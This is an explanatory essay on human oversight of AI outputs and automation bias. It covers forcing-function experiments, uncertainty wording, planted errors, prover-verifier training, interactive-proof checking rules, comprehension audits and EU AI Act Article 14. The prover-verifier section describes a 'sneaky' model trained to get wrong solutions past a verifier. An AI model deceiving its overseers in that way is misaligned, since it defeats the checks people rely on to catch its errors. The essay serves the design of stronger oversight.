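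The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with explanations. One group chose before seeing the AI's suggestions and could then revise, a second had to click a button to see them, and a third had to wait 30 seconds. For comparison, two groups saw the suggestions and explanations immediately, and one of these also saw a confidence percentage whenever the AI was unsure. A sixth group had no AI.

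Participants relied on wrong suggestions significantly less with the forcing designs than with immediate explanations, but they still followed some when they would have done better on their own. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

A design that made people ignore all advice would reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions, so it also matters whether they still accept good ones. Committing to an answer first might make people defend it against good advice. They also need to know something about the subject. Most people have some idea which foods are starchy, but the lawyer who does not practise in the field would only be guessing at the time limit.

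In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the dermatology physicians all answered before they saw the system's advice. They still gave up more than a third of their right answers when the system was wrong, and rejected more than a third of its right answers when their own were wrong. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so the results don't show whether answering first helped, but both errors remained common.

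Longer work may have no single answer to commit to. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people do writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and some did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Doing both exercises may have been worse than doing one.

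But users thought the what-if questions were more helpful. In both experiments, people's opinions poorly predicted which design protected them, so a company that chose a design by user ratings might discard the better one.

### Uncertainty in the model's own words

A model can also indicate which answers the overseer should doubt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is right 80% of the time and expresses doubt about 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Its doubtful answers are then right 40% of the time and the rest 90% of the time, so an overseer who follows its wording can better distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it instead expresses doubt about 20% of its answers regardless of whether they are right, its doubtful answers are right 80% of the time, the same as the rest, and its wording doesn't help her. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't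 help her distinguish them either, and amounts to a request to discount every answer equally.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues in which people adjusted their reliance to how confident a model seemed. In the experiment Kim and colleagues published in 2024, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and were more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

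*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that publicly available models at the time were reluctant to express doubt even when they were wrong. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. People relied heavily on the models' answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty, so people may believe a model that leaves out its doubts nearly as much as one that claims to be sure.

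Zhou and colleagues also examined the rater preferences that developers use to train models, and found that raters disfavoured expressions of uncertainty. Training on these preferences could therefore remove wording that helps overseers, unless developers also reward a model for expressing doubt when its answer is likely to be wrong.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, want a system to do more than express low confidence or add a generic disclaimer. They think it should explain what the user should do about a limitation, and keep to its warning if the user presses for confirmation. A legal research tool might state that it found no ruling on a point after 2019 and tell the lawyer to search for later cases. This would lower the lawyer's confidence in that one claim without affecting her confidence in others, and it would make checking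 quicker. Karnatak and colleagues propose this as a principle and have not tested its effect on error rates.

### Warnings, training and planted errors

An overseer can't tell from a warning about automation bias which outputs are wrong, so at best she discounts them all equally, and she may not discount them at all. The students in the flight simulation knew that their aid made mistakes but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Wrong advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even after 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI.

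Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of clinicians in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching about biases did, perhaps because a general lesson helps only if people remember it when they need it. Liu and Gao found a similar pattern in AI models auditing code. Instructions did not reliably reduce the models' deference to false evidence, but checking each claim separately helped one of two models.

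Training may work better when it shows overseers their own mistakes. An organisation can plant known errors among real outputs, record which ones an overseer accepts, and tell her afterwards, giving her feedback she seldom gets from ordinary work. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught more silent defects after they saw their results, although practice may explain some of the improvement. The organisation would probably have to keep planting errors, since the effect of a visible failure seemed to fade after a single correct task.

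Planted errors also let the organisation estimate an overseer's false acceptance rate, though not very precisely. If she misses 8 of 20, the estimate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 64%. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. People in the study by Beck and colleagues caught simple slips far more often than errors that required applying a definition, so a manager who planted only slips would greatly overestimate how well they catch errors. To measure false rejections, the organisation also needs outputs it has independently confirmed are correct.

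Planting errors can also create a deficit. Suppose 2 in 100 real outputs are wrong and the organisation adds 10 outputs with planted errors, so that 12 of the 110 outputs an overseer sees are wrong. If she learns to expect that rate, she will be 89% confident in a typical output. If the planting then stops and she doesn't adjust, she will still be 89% confident when she should be 98% confident.

### Removing differences in style

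If the way an answer reads sways raters, a developer could rewrite both answers in the same plain format, at similar length, before asking which is more accurate. In the earlier invented example, a model's fluent wording was almost worthless as evidence, but it made an overseer far too confident because she judged it as she would a person's. Removing the difference in wording would deprive her of very little evidence and would prevent most of the excess.

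The results from Steyvers and colleagues give this some support, because longer explanations increased readers' belief in the answers without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. However, the experiment did not test raters who compare rewritten answers.

Rewriting answers in a standard format could also remove useful clues, such as the contradictions that helped people reject wrong explanations in the study by Si and colleagues. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a clear layout made the error in one program easy to find. A standard format should therefore keep every claim and make the answer's structure easier to see. A developer could test the format by showing raters the same answers in original and rewritten form and comparing how often they accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. The test would also count the time someone spends checking that the rewriting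 introduced no errors.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can verify

A more ambitious approach is to train the model to write answers that are easy to check. Researchers have done this with prover-verifier games, in which a strong model writes solutions and a weaker one judges them. Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that such training made solutions easier to check for people with limited time, according to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026).

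Kirchner and colleagues trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers were correct. A stronger model wrote the solutions in two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and as a "sneaky" prover, for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers also trained the verifier on the sneaky solutions, so polish alone became a less reliable way to get a solution accepted.

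As training progressed, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The method therefore makes an honest model's work easier to check, but doesn't protect people from a model that is trying to mislead them. Training also requires known answers. A developer who wanted checkable legal notes would first need many notes that experts had graded accurately, or would have to hope that training on mathematics also made legal notes easier to check.

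### Human-model dialogue as an interactive proof

An overseer has to decide how much checking is enough, however clearly a model writes. Zhang and colleagues propose a rule based on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. Under this rule, the overseer counts only passed checks as evidence for a claim. She can use the model's explanations to decide what to check next, but even persuasive explanations don't count toward accepting the claim.

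One example is checking a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no overlap between a speaker's two sessions, then draws one at random and checks it against the records. If the schedule breaks at least one of the J requirements, each draw has at least a 1/J chance of finding a broken one, whatever the model writes.

The rule allows for human mistakes. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest chance that the overseer does the check correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

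1 − c × (1 − q)

She multiplies these figures together as checks succeed, and accepts the claim when the product falls to her limit for false acceptance, such as 5%. She rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of time. A true claim may fail if the model supplies poor material or she makes a mistake. If the model supplies adequate material with probability at least a, a true claim passes n checks with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ. Each extra check therefore makes false acceptance less likely but can make false rejection more likely.

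Zhang and colleagues apply this to the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. A reviewer can test the product with a random column of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time and takes much less work than multiplying the matrices again. Under their assumptions about human reliability, five such tests limit false acceptance to 3.3% and false rejection to 8.9%. With the same total effort, multiplying the matrices again could result in up to 6.2% false acceptance, because the reviewer might make a mistake. A sixth test, if equally reliable, would halve the limit on false acceptance to about 1.6% but raise the limit on false rejection to about 10.6%.

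For a schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who checks correctly 90% of the time, the rule requires 332 passed checks to limit the chance of false acceptance to 5%, but the paper's example allows her only 20. Over 332 checks she would also almost certainly make a mistake, so the rule could give almost no guarantee that she would accept a sound schedule. She would do better to have a simple program check all 100 requirements.

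The mathematical guarantees hold if the assumed error rates are correct, but Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether people can carry out the checks reliably. Many tasks also lack a suitable list to sample from. A legal note can be wrong because it omits a case, and nobody can find that omission by sampling from the note. Even when people can break an argument into steps, the individual steps may be hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

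In their simulations, one model questioned another without the prescribed checks. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers unchanged, and 67% of its right ones. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones. A different pair did better on these harder questions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro accepting 37% of GPT-5.5's wrong first answers and 73% of its right ones. The value of dialogue without prescribed checks therefore varies with the models and the questions, which is a good reason to want checks with a known chance of finding an error.

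### Comprehension audits

An organisation can also test whether its overseers understand what they have approved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for laboratories where AI now writes most of the code. Independent auditors choose and study a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They then call the people responsible, at short notice, to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes.

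The contributors have to explain how the work was designed, what it does and how it can fail, without using AI to produce their answers. Between them, they need to understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process thoroughly, and know the results well. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. If they fail, the laboratory must pause any release that depends on the work until they can show they understand it.

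If a fraction f of all work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n randomly chosen audits is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is 10%, 22 audits give a 90% chance. This assumes that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they recognised only 70%, the laboratory would need 32 audits.

Auditors can give a contributor who talks well too much credibility, because he may seem to understand more than he does. Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to assess understanding rather than fluency or confidence, and to ask follow-up questions when an answer may be rehearsed. They also want auditors to allow for anxiety and for people speaking a second language, since failing someone unfairly would delay sound work.

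No one has yet tried the audits in practice. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, or roughly 52 hours per audit. They expect people to be more careful if they know they might be audited, and cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

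They also present evidence that reviewers are giving code less attention. In public AI projects, human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell by more than half between early 2024 and mid-2026. But regular contributors' output nearly tripled over the same period, so the rate could have fallen by a similar amount even if reviewers wrote as many comments as before. The figures suggest that attention is spread more thinly, but they don't measure how much people understood. Understanding also doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs, since a researcher might explain an experiment perfectly and still be too confident in its result.

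### What institutions owe their overseers

Fricker argues in *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* that public institutions, as well as individuals, need the virtue of testimonial justice. In AI oversight, an institution decides how long a reviewer has for each output, whether she learns of her mistakes, and whether a rejection counts against her. She can do little about excess credibility if her employer expects her to approve forty reports an hour.

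Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand a system's capabilities and limitations and remain aware of automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't clearly specify how much understanding it requires. The evidence on warnings and training suggests that awareness of automation bias will help little unless overseers also have the time and means to check the system's outputs.

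Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person accepts 20% of wrong matches and rejects 10% of right ones, and their mistakes are independent, requiring both to agree cuts false acceptances to 4% but raises false rejections to 19%. If the same confident display misleads both people, the second check may stop far fewer errors.
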